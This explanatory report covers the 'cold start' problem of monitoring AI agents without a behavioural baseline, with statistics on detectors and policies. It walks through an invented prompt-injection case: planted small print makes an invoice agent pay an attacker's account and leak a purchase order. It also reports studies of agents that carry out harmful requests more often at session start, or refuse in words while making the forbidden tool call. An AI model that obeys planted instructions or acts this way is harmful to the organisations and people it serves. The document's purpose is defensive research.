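# Securing AI agents that have no history: the cold start problem

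## What a baseline is, and when an agent lacks one

The cold start problem in AI security is the difficulty of protecting an AI agent that has little or no recorded activity. Many defences learn what an agent normally does, called its baseline, then flag or block whatever departs from it. An agent has no baseline on its first day. An established agent also lacks one when it moves to a new company or its owner replaces the model inside it. These are also the times when the people responsible for the agent know least about how it will behave.

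In this report, an agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling software tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a loop. A person states a task in ordinary language, and the model calls one tool after another until it has completed the task. A tool call is one request to a tool with its arguments, such as "send email to X". A trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls, inputs and outputs from one run.

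Much of the worry about agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. Developers can't simply forbid agents to act on what they read, because helpful instructions arrive the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is supposed to change an agent's behaviour, since the agent learns from it how to use the tool. An agent summarising a software bug report may also discover that the bug depends on a second one, and sensibly decide to summarise both.

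### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a mid-sized company gives an agent tools to read supplier emails, look up purchase orders, schedule payments and send replies. The table compares a normal run with a hijacked one. In the hijacked run, an attacker has sent an invoice in the supplier's name. The attacker uses small print at the bottom to instruct any automated system to pay the account ending 9051 and send a copy of the purchase order to an outside address.

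| Step | Normal run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read email from Norwood Paper: invoice for $1,840 | Read email in Norwood Paper's name: invoice for $1,840, plus the planted line |
| 2 | Look up purchase order 2209: $1,840, goods received | Look up purchase order 2209: $1,840, goods received |
| 3 | Schedule payment of $1,840 to the account ending 3306 | Schedule payment of $1,840 to the account ending 9051 |
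| 4 | Send reply to the sender with the payment date | Send reply to the sender with the payment date |
| 5 | (run ends) | Send purchase order 2209 to an outside address |

The first four calls in both runs use the same tools in the same order. Only the account number differs, and that could be legitimate, since suppliers do change banks. Someone who had watched the agent pay Norwood Paper forty times into the account ending 3306 would stop at step 3, but someone watching for the first time would have no reason to. The hijacked run doesn't use a different sequence of tools until step 5, when the payment is already in the queue.

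### Policies and detectors

A company can defend such an agent in two ways. One is a security policy, a set of rules enforced outside the model that determine which tool calls the agent may make, with which arguments and in which order. The rule "Pay only accounts in the supplier register" would stop the theft at step 3 on the agent's first day.

For ordinary software, the developer writes the policy or an analyst infers it from the code. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that neither method works for an agent, because there may be no developer's intent beyond the user's request and there is no fixed program to analyse. Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and blocks access to everything else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a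 summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. One solution is policy learning, which derives the policy automatically from recorded activity, but a new agent has no recorded activity to learn from.

The other defence is an anomaly detector, a program that flags departures from a baseline. The baseline is a description of the agent's normal activity, learned from its traces. Companies have long kept baselines of their human staff's activity, such as which systems people open and when they log in. Findlay Whitelaw of the security vendor Exabeam argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that baselines designed for people transfer badly to agents. An agent may legitimately work at 3 am or use dozens of services within seconds.

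Detectors and policies make two kinds of error. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate runs or calls that a defence flags or blocks, and the miss rate is the share of malicious or forbidden ones that it lets through. A defence can eliminate false alarms by flagging nothing, or misses by flagging everything, but keeping both rates low at once is hard. An anomaly detector needs a good baseline to do so.

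### An old problem with a borrowed name

The phrase "cold start" comes from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products to people. In *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002) used it for recommending items that nobody has yet rated. They noted that others had already used it for a business that knows almost nothing about its customers' preferences. In their experiments, they withheld every rating for 331 of 1,682 films and tried to predict which people had rated those films and how highly. Methods that rely purely on other people's ratings can't make these predictions, so the researchers recommended films whose casts resembled those of films a person had already rated.

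They point out that if a system estimates the chance that a person will see a film from how often that has happened in the data, every blank in the data becomes a probability of zero, which is unrealistic. An anomaly detector makes the same mistake if it assumes that any kind of payment missing from its records is illegitimate.

Security researchers had encountered this problem well before 2002. Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's activity and flagging departures from it. New users had no profile, so Denning suggested using templates. When someone first used a program or file, the system would create a profile from the matching template and update it from then on. The template specified what to measure and which statistical model to apply, but it contained no observations of that user.

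Denning saw that new users would set off too many alarms, partly because they were still learning the system, but that a malicious newcomer would get through if the security officer ignored those alarms. As partial remedies, Denning suggested starting with wide tolerances that narrow as observations accumulate, and comparing new users with users in general.

Nine years later, in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead of users. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as "open" or "read". For each program, they built a database of which calls follow which at a distance of one place, two places and so on, up to a lookahead of *k* places. To score a new run of *L* calls, they counted the pairs of calls missing from the database and divided by the number of pairs possible, *k*(*L*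 − (*k* + 1)/2). In their example, changing one call in a run of eight, with a lookahead of three, produces four mismatches out of a possible eighteen, or 22%.

The researchers still needed a baseline of normal behavior. Their main subject was sendmail, a program that delivers email, and they considered recording real users' mail. But real mail might not cover every legitimate variation, and anything it left out would later trigger a false alarm. To build a baseline without a history of real use, they listed the ways mail can vary, such as length, forwarding and bounced messages, and composed 112 artificial messages to cover them. When further normal messages produced mismatches, they added those to the database too.

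The method worked well for sendmail. The 112 messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, and almost no new entries appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. Successful attacks on sendmail and on lpr, a printing program with its own database, scored between 0.3% and 4.2% at a sequence length of six, compared with zero for normal mail. These margins are thin, and a forwarding loop, in which a configuration mistake makes two accounts bounce mail back and forth, scored 1.8%, well above the weakest attack. A departure from the baseline is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can't by itself show whether the cause is an attack or a mistake.

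Forrest and colleagues expected this regularity because the code of most programs is static and system calls sit at fixed places in it. That reasoning does not apply to an agent, which in effect writes a new program for each task.

With a thin baseline, the same count applied to tool calls can score a harmless run higher than a hijacked one. Suppose the lookahead is three and the invoice agent's baseline is a single trace, the normal run in the table. The hijacked run has five calls and so nine possible pairs. Three of those pairs are new, all because of the extra email at the end, so the score is 33%. If the attacker wanted only the money and left out that email (step 5), the run would score zero, because the method ignores arguments such as account numbers. But suppose an honest invoice lacks a purchase order number, and the agent reads it and writes back to ask for the number. That run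 has two calls and one pair, and it scores 100% because the baseline contains no reply that comes directly after reading an email.

### Situations that produce a cold start

A new agent is the clearest case of an agent without a baseline. If nobody has run the invoice agent anywhere, there are no traces of it. At least five other situations leave a security team in a similar position.

- A known agent arrives in a new organisation. Its vendor may hold thousands of traces from other customers, but those customers have other suppliers and other approval limits. Forrest and colleagues expected even a mail program's database to depend on the software version, the configuration, local administrative policies and usage patterns, and they reran their messages on each variant they tried.
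- A new user starts giving the agent work. The user's own history is only a partial guide, because an agent may open systems that the person never uses directly, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, observes.
- Someone changes the model or the set of tools. The old traces then describe an agent that no longer exists in quite that form.
- The agent, or its user, returns after a long silence. One healthcare security leader told of authorised users who log in several times over three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A detector that treats the return as suspicious flags people for doing their jobs.
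- The agent lives for seconds. A software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic and still struggle to work out which agent produced it.

These situations differ in what a security team can fall back on. When an agent changes owners, users or models, the team has earlier traces that are nearly right and must decide how far to trust them. With a brand-new agent, the team can wait for a history to build up, at some risk in the meantime. The 30-second agent will never have a useful history of its own, so any baseline has to describe the whole class of such agents, and the team must first be able to tell which class a given burst of traffic belongs to.

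### How many organisations have a baseline

Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security software and so has a commercial interest in the findings, published a survey of security professionals on November 5, 2026. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% said they were unable to establish safe baselines for agent activity. Pogorelec describes the answers as ratings, with nearly half of respondents calling their organisation "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining such baselines and about two in five calling it very or extremely effective.

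That leaves perhaps one respondent in seven in between, which is an odd distribution for a self-assessment. The respondents may have had different kinds of baseline in mind. A daily count of an agent's tool calls could be called a baseline, and so could a record of which accounts it pays for which suppliers. A company that had only the daily count could honestly answer "very effective" and still miss the theft in the table.

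In a separate question, respondents reported what their organisations monitor, and those answers are probably more reliable. Of their organisations, 76.2% had baselines for user sign-ins and authentication. Roughly half had baselines for each of three kinds of software identity: AI agents, API integrations (which exchange data between applications) and service accounts (which software uses to run jobs such as backups). The shortfall therefore seems to affect software identities in general, including kinds that companies have had for decades, so the novelty of agents can explain only part of it.

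Even so, about 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. This is hard to reconcile with the coverage figures, unless respondents based their confidence on something other than baselines.

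## How much history a detector or a learned policy needs

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* to build a baseline from two to four weeks of measurements, such as how often the agent uses each tool. Weeks are a rough guide, because most of the statistics depend on how many runs or calls the security team has observed. If the invoice agent handles five invoices each working day, it produces 50 runs in two weeks and 100 in four. A busier agent could produce as many in a few minutes, but that sample probably wouldn't cover a month-end.

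Some fairly old results from statistics show how far 50 or 100 runs go.

### Setting an alarm threshold

An anomaly detector typically gives each run a score, with higher scores for stranger runs, and someone has to decide which scores should trigger an alert. In conformal anomaly detection, the detector ranks the new run's score among the scores of *n* runs known to be normal. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula:

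*p* = (1 + number of normal runs that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

The result is a p-value, and a low one means that few normal runs look as strange. If the detector flags every run with a p-value of 1% or less, its false alarm rate will average at most 1%. This guarantee holds for any scoring method, although a poor one will miss more attacks. It requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the old runs and a normal new run come from the same source and that their order carries no information.

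A new agent's short history limits how low the p-value can go. With *n* normal runs, the lowest possible value is 1/(*n* + 1), which occurs when the new run outscores all of them. After 20 runs, that minimum is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a detector set to flag at 1% would flag nothing, whatever the agent did. A 1% false alarm rate needs at least 99 normal runs, and 0.1% needs 999. At five invoices a day, an agent would take 20 working days to reach 99 runs and 200 to reach 999.

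These runs are in addition to the ones used to train the scoring method. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe ways to use the same runs for both purposes, but the guarantees are weaker.

Even with 99 runs, the 1% false alarm rate is only an average over all the sets of normal runs a company might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. A real company has just one set, which may be an unlucky one. The paper also describes how the actual false alarm rate varies from set to set. With 99 runs and a 1% threshold, the chance that it exceeds *x* works out at (1 − *x*)⁹⁹, so the company has a 14% chance of a rate above 2% and a 5% chance of one above 3%. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves this spread.

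Checking runs in batches can require far more history. A security team may care more about what share of its alerts are false than about how many normal runs it flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits that share. It sorts the *m* p-values in a batch and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th lowest is no greater than *αk*/*m*, where *α* is the tolerated share of false alerts. It then flags the runs with the *k* lowest p-values.

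*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 observations are ranked against 1,000 normal ones, with *α* at 10%. The lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure can't flag anything unless it flags at least ten observations at once. If the batch contains only five anomalies, even a perfect scoring method finds just 3.1% of them on average, but if it contains ten, the method finds them all. By the same arithmetic, a hijacked run in a batch of 1,000 can't trigger an alert by itself until the company has 9,999 normal runs to rank it against.

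### Estimating how much behaviour is still unseen

The simplest learned policy is an allow-list, which permits the kinds of tool call that appear in the traces and blocks everything else. How often it blocks legitimate work depends on how much legitimate behaviour the traces missed. The Good–Turing method estimates this from the traces themselves. It puts the chance that the next call is of an unseen kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of calls. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) attributes the method to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher and a 1953 paper by Good.

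Calls already in the traces can be used to estimate the chance that the next call will be of a new kind. Suppose a certain kind of call turns up with probability *p* each time. The chance that it is missing from the first *N* calls and then turns up in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next call is new. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in *N* + 1 calls is *N* + 1 times the same sum, because the single appearance could fall in any of *N* + 1 places. Dividing that expected number by *N* + 1 therefore gives the chance that the next call is new. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, sets out this identity, which assumes that calls are independent draws from an unchanging distribution.

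Suppose the invoice agent has made 200 calls, and 30 kinds of call have occurred only once, many of them payments to suppliers who have billed once. The estimated chance that the next call will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. If calls were independent, the chance that a five-call run contained nothing new would be 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so the allow-list would interrupt about 56% of such runs.

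Calls within a run aren't independent, though. A new supplier brings a new email address, purchase order and bank account at once. If new calls always filled a whole run, the allow-list would interrupt 15% of runs, which is still about four a week. If no run contained more than one new call, it would interrupt 75%.

The 15% estimate is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimation method to study facts that appear once in a model's training data, quotes an error bound. With probability 1 − *γ*, the estimate lies within 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*) of the true value. For 200 calls and 95% confidence, that margin is 36 percentage points, so the true chance of a new kind of call could be as high as 51%. Reducing the margin to five points would take a little over 10,000 calls. The bound covers the worst case and the actual error will usually be smaller, but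 a team with 200 calls has little basis for treating an estimate of 10% differently from one of 20%.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined version of the method to estimate how many theorems a language model could produce but hasn't yet. In principle, a team could use it to forecast how many new kinds of call will appear in another month.

The estimate and the allow-list both depend on what the team counts as a kind of call. If the team counts only tool names, the invoice agent has four kinds and uses them all in its first run. The estimate is 100% after that run, because the agent has used each tool once, and zero after the second. An allow-list of tool names will therefore interrupt almost nothing, but it will permit the payment to the account ending 9051. If the team counts each combination of tool and bank account as a separate kind, the allow-list will block that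 payment, but it will also block the first payment to every honest new supplier. If the team counts the full text of every email, nearly every reply will be new, no matter how much history the agent has.

### Bounding the incident rate after a clean start

A company might relax once its agent has worked for a few weeks without an incident. If each run has the same probability *p* of an incident and runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Drug researchers use it when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

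After 60 clean runs, the upper limit on the error rate is 5%, because the invoice agent could mishandle one invoice in twenty and still have a 5% chance of producing that record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and finds that ruling out a 1% rate of harm takes 299 clean trials.

The table gives exact figures for the invoice agent at five runs a day, alongside the lowest p-value its detector could produce.

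| Clean runs | Working days | Lowest possible p-value | Upper limit on incident rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 4 | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 12 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 99 | 20 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 60 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 999 | 200 | 0.10% | 0.30% |

The last column assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who find zero adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the invoice agent pays a thief, the run will look clean until the real supplier complains, which may be a month later.

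The number of runs can also exaggerate the evidence. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cutting off network access during grading would make a benchmark wrongly reject software fixes written by coding agents. The benchmark rejected none of the 59 fixes whose grading setup was affected by the change. If those fixes are independent, the upper limit on the rejection rate is 4.95%. But they came from only 25 tasks, and if the tasks are the independent units, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. The researchers also couldn't evaluate 13 comparable fixes, and counting those as rejections raises the limit for fixes to 27.17%.

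The invoice agent could have the same problem. If its 60 clean runs involved 12 suppliers, and runs for the same supplier tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 12 observations than 60. The upper limit on the share of suppliers affected is then 22%. AI companies' own test results need similar care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several and finds that an OpenAI figure counts repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic figure counts tasks tried up to 30 times each. Neither number can simply replace *n* in the formula.

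A clean record is also weak evidence that an agent resists attacks if nobody attacked it. Sixty good runs without an attack suggest that attacks are uncommon, but the agent might still obey the first planted instruction it reads. Deliberate tests can be far more informative than waiting. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failure to break a model cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. If ordinary prompts cause harm 0.1% of the time in an unsafe model and 0.05% of the time in a safe one, the same reduction takes about 4,400 clean results.

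### Working out how many alerts are real

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor monitors every customer's copy at once, for a total of 10,000 runs a day, and 10 of those runs are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious runs and has a 1% false alarm rate. Each day it flags nine malicious runs and about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are real. In general, if *π* is the share of runs that are malicious, *D* the share of those that the detector catches and *F* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

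*πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Axelsson used this reasoning in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) to argue that false alarms limit intrusion detection more than missed attacks do. In the version published the following year, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have 58% of its alerts be real. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

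For half of the vendor's alerts to be real, its detector could raise only nine false alarms a day, a rate of 0.09%. Reaching that rate with the ranking method takes about 1,100 normal runs. The rarer attacks are, the more history a detector needs for the same share of its alerts to be real.

Researchers who test detectors on agents have mostly avoided this difficulty by using test sets with a high share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then trained several detectors on synthetic traces of both hijacked and legitimate runs. One detector, which combined counts of each tool's calls with features such as run length, caught 77% of hijacked runs and flagged 19% of legitimate ones. If 2% of runs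 were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the vendor's rate of 0.1%, about one alert in 250 would be real.

These figures also depend on the mix of harmless runs. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, but 39% of those selected for being hard to distinguish from attacks. If 2% of runs were attacks, 11.7% of alerts would be real if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard cases. A company with a new agent doesn't know how common attacks will be or how closely its harmless runs will resemble them.

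*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar gap for a detector of failed runs. Between 97% and 99% of its flags were correct on test data in which 87% of runs had failed, but at realistic failure rates most flags would be false. The paper recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts the staff can handle, which keeps the workload manageable but doesn't make the alerts more accurate. If the vendor's staff can examine 20 alerts a day, the detector should flag 0.2% of runs, and the ranking method then needs at least 499 normal runs.

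### Why agents need more history than ordinary programs

The mail program that Forrest and colleagues studied produced almost nothing new after about 3,000 system calls. An agent is less likely to settle down like this, because it can take different steps in response to the same request. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required looking things up and ran each question ten times. Even with only three tools, the most consistent model averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and the least consistent averaged 4.2.

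Counts like these can overstate the variety because, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out, they treat a run with one extra step as an entirely new sequence. An allow-list of whole sequences would have the same fault and would block that run.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how consistently agents choose tools and, separately, how consistently they choose the arguments they give those tools. Six models each carried out 19 office tasks ten times, producing 1,140 traces. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Argument similarity was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones. Most of this variation was harmless, such as a differently formatted date, and it was not significantly related to whether the agent completed the task.

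This makes the invoice agent harder to guard, because the thief changes an argument. A detector that checks only the order of tools has a fairly stable baseline but misses the new account number. Comparing all the arguments would reveal the new number, but only among other differences such as reworded replies and reformatted dates. Yagubyan suggests a reliability check that takes little compute because it compares only the first two calls with a reference trace, since 60% of divergences begin in those calls. In the invoice example, that check would finish just before the theft at step 3.

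Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be more consistent. But Yagubyan's simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, while real inboxes and databases change, which would add variation.

Differences between tasks are a separate problem. Sanna (2025) notes in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* that an agent's traces vary with the complexity of the task, the tools available and the underlying model, which makes "normal" hard to define. A single baseline for all tasks has to accept even the most unusual legitimate task, so a hijacked run that is no more unusual can go undetected. The alternative is a separate baseline for each type of task, but each baseline needs its own history. If disputed invoices arrive once a week, collecting 99 of them takes almost two years. New types of task also keep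 adding calls that the agent has made only once, so the Good–Turing estimate falls slowly.

The runs are also not independent. Mehta could treat repeated runs as independent because the agents searched a fixed collection of documents, and warns that this would fail if earlier runs could modify a shared database. The invoice agent does modify one. Once it has scheduled a payment, a later run that looks up the same order finds the payment already scheduled. A burst of similar invoices can also make one odd but harmless pattern set off dozens of alerts in a morning, even if the average false alarm rate over a year is correct.

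Collecting more of the same data won't correct a biased sample. In a physics study, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), the normal data used to set the threshold differed systematically from the data under test, and adding more normal data did not reduce the excess false alarms. Reweighting the data removed most of the error but roughly doubled the amount needed to reach a given p-value. For the invoice agent, 1,000 runs from the first half of the month would give a precise threshold for that half, but the threshold could still be wrong for the second half.

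### Policies that are too strict or too loose

A policy learned from too few traces can be too strict and block legitimate work that the traces did not include, or it can generalise too far and be too loose, permitting attacks.

Suppose the invoice agent has completed three runs, each paying a different supplier. One policy-learning program might produce a policy that lets the agent pay only those three accounts, which would block payment to an honest fourth supplier. Another program might produce one that lets it pay any account as long as it looks up a purchase order first, which would permit the payment to the thief. Both policies fit all three traces, so the traces can't show which is better.

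The program designer's assumption about which details may vary determines the outcome. A sensible designer would let amounts vary up to the purchase order total and keep each supplier tied to its own account. But these rules come from knowing how invoices work, and no number of unlabelled traces would establish them with certainty. The contents of the early traces also matter. If they cover only easy cases, the policy will tend to be too strict, and if they include mistakes or an attack that nobody noticed, it may permit the same thing again.

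A single policy can make both errors. A rule based only on the order in which an agent calls its tools, like the pair count applied to the invoice agent earlier, could block a legitimate request for a missing order number and still allow the theft.

Detectors have the same problem, and it can be hard to predict which way they will fail. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* lists both excessive false alarms and missed detections as results of running a detector without a baseline. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the detector described earlier, as if every tool were new, its false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. The rate for a second detector, which read the sequence of tools, rose from 4.5% to 74%. Neither detector had learned how to handle an unknown tool, and their fallback values happened to push legitimate runs towards the "attack"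 side. When the researchers hid some tool names at random during training, the second detector's false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

Another of their detectors converted each step's text into numbers that represent its meaning, so even a new tool name gave it some information. The researchers trained it on four fields of work and tested it on a fifth. When the fifth was medical, coding or web tasks, its false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. It missed 65% of hijacked runs when the fifth was banking and 38% when it was email, compared with about 20% in familiar fields. The same design was therefore too strict in some fields and too loose in others, and the researchers needed labelled attacks to find out which.

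A company with a new agent usually has no labelled attacks, and it will notice a policy that is too strict much sooner than one that is too loose. If a strict policy blocks a payment to a supplier, somebody complains that week, but a loose policy appears to work until someone attacks the agent. A team that adjusts its policy in response to complaints will therefore keep loosening it and won't know when it has gone too far.

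## Why some agents behave less safely at the start of a session

A cold start can also happen at the beginning of a session, which is one continuous conversation between an agent and its users. A language model normally carries nothing over from earlier sessions, so it starts each one with only its standing instructions, a list of tools and the first request. This session-level cold start differs from the deployment-level one, in which a monitor has no records of the agent.

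A monitor can lack history when the model's conversation doesn't, and the reverse is also possible. After a year, the invoice agent has left about 1,250 traces, which gives its monitor plenty to learn from. But if the company opens a new session every morning, the model still starts each day with an empty conversation. By late afternoon on the agent's first day, the model has a few invoices in its conversation, while the monitor has almost no traces to learn from.

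An empty conversation seems to make agents less safe. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* that seven models carried out more harmful requests at the start of a session than after a few ordinary tasks.

### The SODA benchmark

To measure the effect, the researchers built a benchmark called SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents). It has 16 simulated environments, such as a bank account, an email inbox and a hospital's patient records, each with three to eight tools. Each environment has five scenarios, and each scenario has 20 ordinary tasks and five harmful requests, making 400 harmful requests in total. In the bank environment, an ordinary task might be to pay an electricity bill, and a harmful request might be to set up recurring payments into a Ponzi scheme.

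The agent completes up to 20 ordinary tasks with working tools and then receives a harmful request in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 read each run and judged whether the agent had carried out the harmful action or meant to. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each agent handled safely. The last two columns come from a repeat of the test with a short safety instruction added to the model's standing instructions. All seven models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

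| Model | No earlier tasks | After 1 task | After 5 | After 20 | With safety instruction, no earlier tasks | With safety instruction, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 | 14.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 | 78.6 | 78.8 |
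| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 87.7 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 94.8 |

Without the safety instruction, the gains range from 8.9 percentage points for Gemma-4-26B to 52.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of that range comes from the models starting with different failure rates. The share of harmful requests mishandled fell from 94% to 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 8% for Gemma-4-26B, so both roughly halved their failures. Three other models also roughly halved theirs, and the remaining two cut theirs by about a third.

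Most of the improvement comes early. Averaged over the seven models, 20 tasks add 25 points. The first task adds 11 of those points, the first five add 19, and the first ten add 23.

The effect also appeared on two existing benchmarks that normally present each harmful task by itself. When the researchers put 20 ordinary tasks before the 176 harmful tasks in AgentHarm, the average safe rate rose by 23 points. On Agent Safety Bench, whose 2,000 tasks include less obvious dangers, the average rate rose by 8 points, and no model's rate ended above 59%.

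One possible weakness is that the judge for both SODA and AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.6, read the whole conversation before scoring it. If it became more lenient after pages of harmless work, the results would show the same pattern. Agent Safety Bench uses a different judge, which may be one reason for its smaller gain. But leniency can't be the whole explanation, because some histories with just as many turns made agents less safe.

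### Which part of the history matters

Those histories come from an experiment in which Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation. In some versions they kept the real requests and swapped the agent's replies for short agreeable text ("Sure, I can help"), random text or nothing. In others they kept the real replies and swapped the requests, or replaced both sides. Averaging their results over the seven models gives these safe rates:

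| Earlier conversation | Average safe rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 20 real requests, real replies | 72% |
| 20 real requests, agreeable text as replies | 81% |
| 20 real requests, random text as replies | 85% |
| 20 real requests, empty replies | 71% |
| Random text as requests, real replies | 64% |
| Empty requests, real replies | 62% |
| Random text on both sides | 62% |
| Empty turns on both sides | 54% |

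The researchers conclude that the requests matter more than the replies. Adding real requests to a history of empty turns raises the safe rate by 17 points, while adding real replies raises it by 8.

Oddly, random replies make an agent safer than its own real work does. This may be partly because these agents had partly stopped using their tools, which would also keep them from carrying out some harmful requests. On API-Bank, a test of whether an agent makes the right tool calls, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 79% to 50% after 20 agreeable but fake replies. Real work caused no such drop on average, so the rise from 47% to 72% is better evidence of a genuine safety gain than the higher figures are.

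The averages also don't show how much the effect varied between models. Random text on both sides raised Llama-3.1-8B's safe rate from 6% to 70%, a larger increase than real tasks produced, but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 44% to 38%.

### Possible explanations

Sun and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary tasks gradually activate an "agent persona", a cautious professional character that the standing instructions alone don't bring out. The random-text results fit this poorly, since gibberish shouldn't make a model act more like a careful professional.

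The researchers also recorded the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They took these from the first token (roughly, the first word) of each response to a harmful request and projected them onto two dimensions. A straight line separated the runs that ended safely from those that didn't with more than 90% accuracy. As the history grew longer, the hidden states for the same requests moved across the line to the safe side.

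So the outcome is largely predictable before the agent writes anything. But the researchers fitted the line to the outcomes, and if more runs end safely, more points will fall on the safe side. The analysis doesn't show what causes that shift.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests more directly how persona affects safety, although in chat models without tools. It identifies a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a model's default assistant character. Shifting the hidden states toward that character made three models less likely to give harmful answers to role-play attacks, and requests for bounded, practical tasks kept models close to it. Both findings support the persona idea. However, a model's position along this direction depended mostly on the latest user message and hardly at all on its earlier position. If an agent persona works the same way, 20 earlier tasks should make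 little difference once the harmful request arrives.

A long working session can also move a model away from its usual assistant style. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this shift in 17 of 23 models after a real coding session. For example, a model that would normally deny having preferences might name a favourite programming language. The shift appeared early, like the gains in SODA, but its size depended on which AI model judged it. The study didn't measure harmful behaviour.

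Another possibility is that models learn to refuse mainly in chat and refuse less reliably when they have tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that models often comply with harmful requests more as agents than as chatbots. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that wrote a refusal while making the prohibited tool call. A session that opens with a list of tools and a single request may look least like the chats in which the model learned to refuse, and any conversation might make it more like them. That would explain why even meaningless turns help most of the models, though not why they harm Qwen3-4B.

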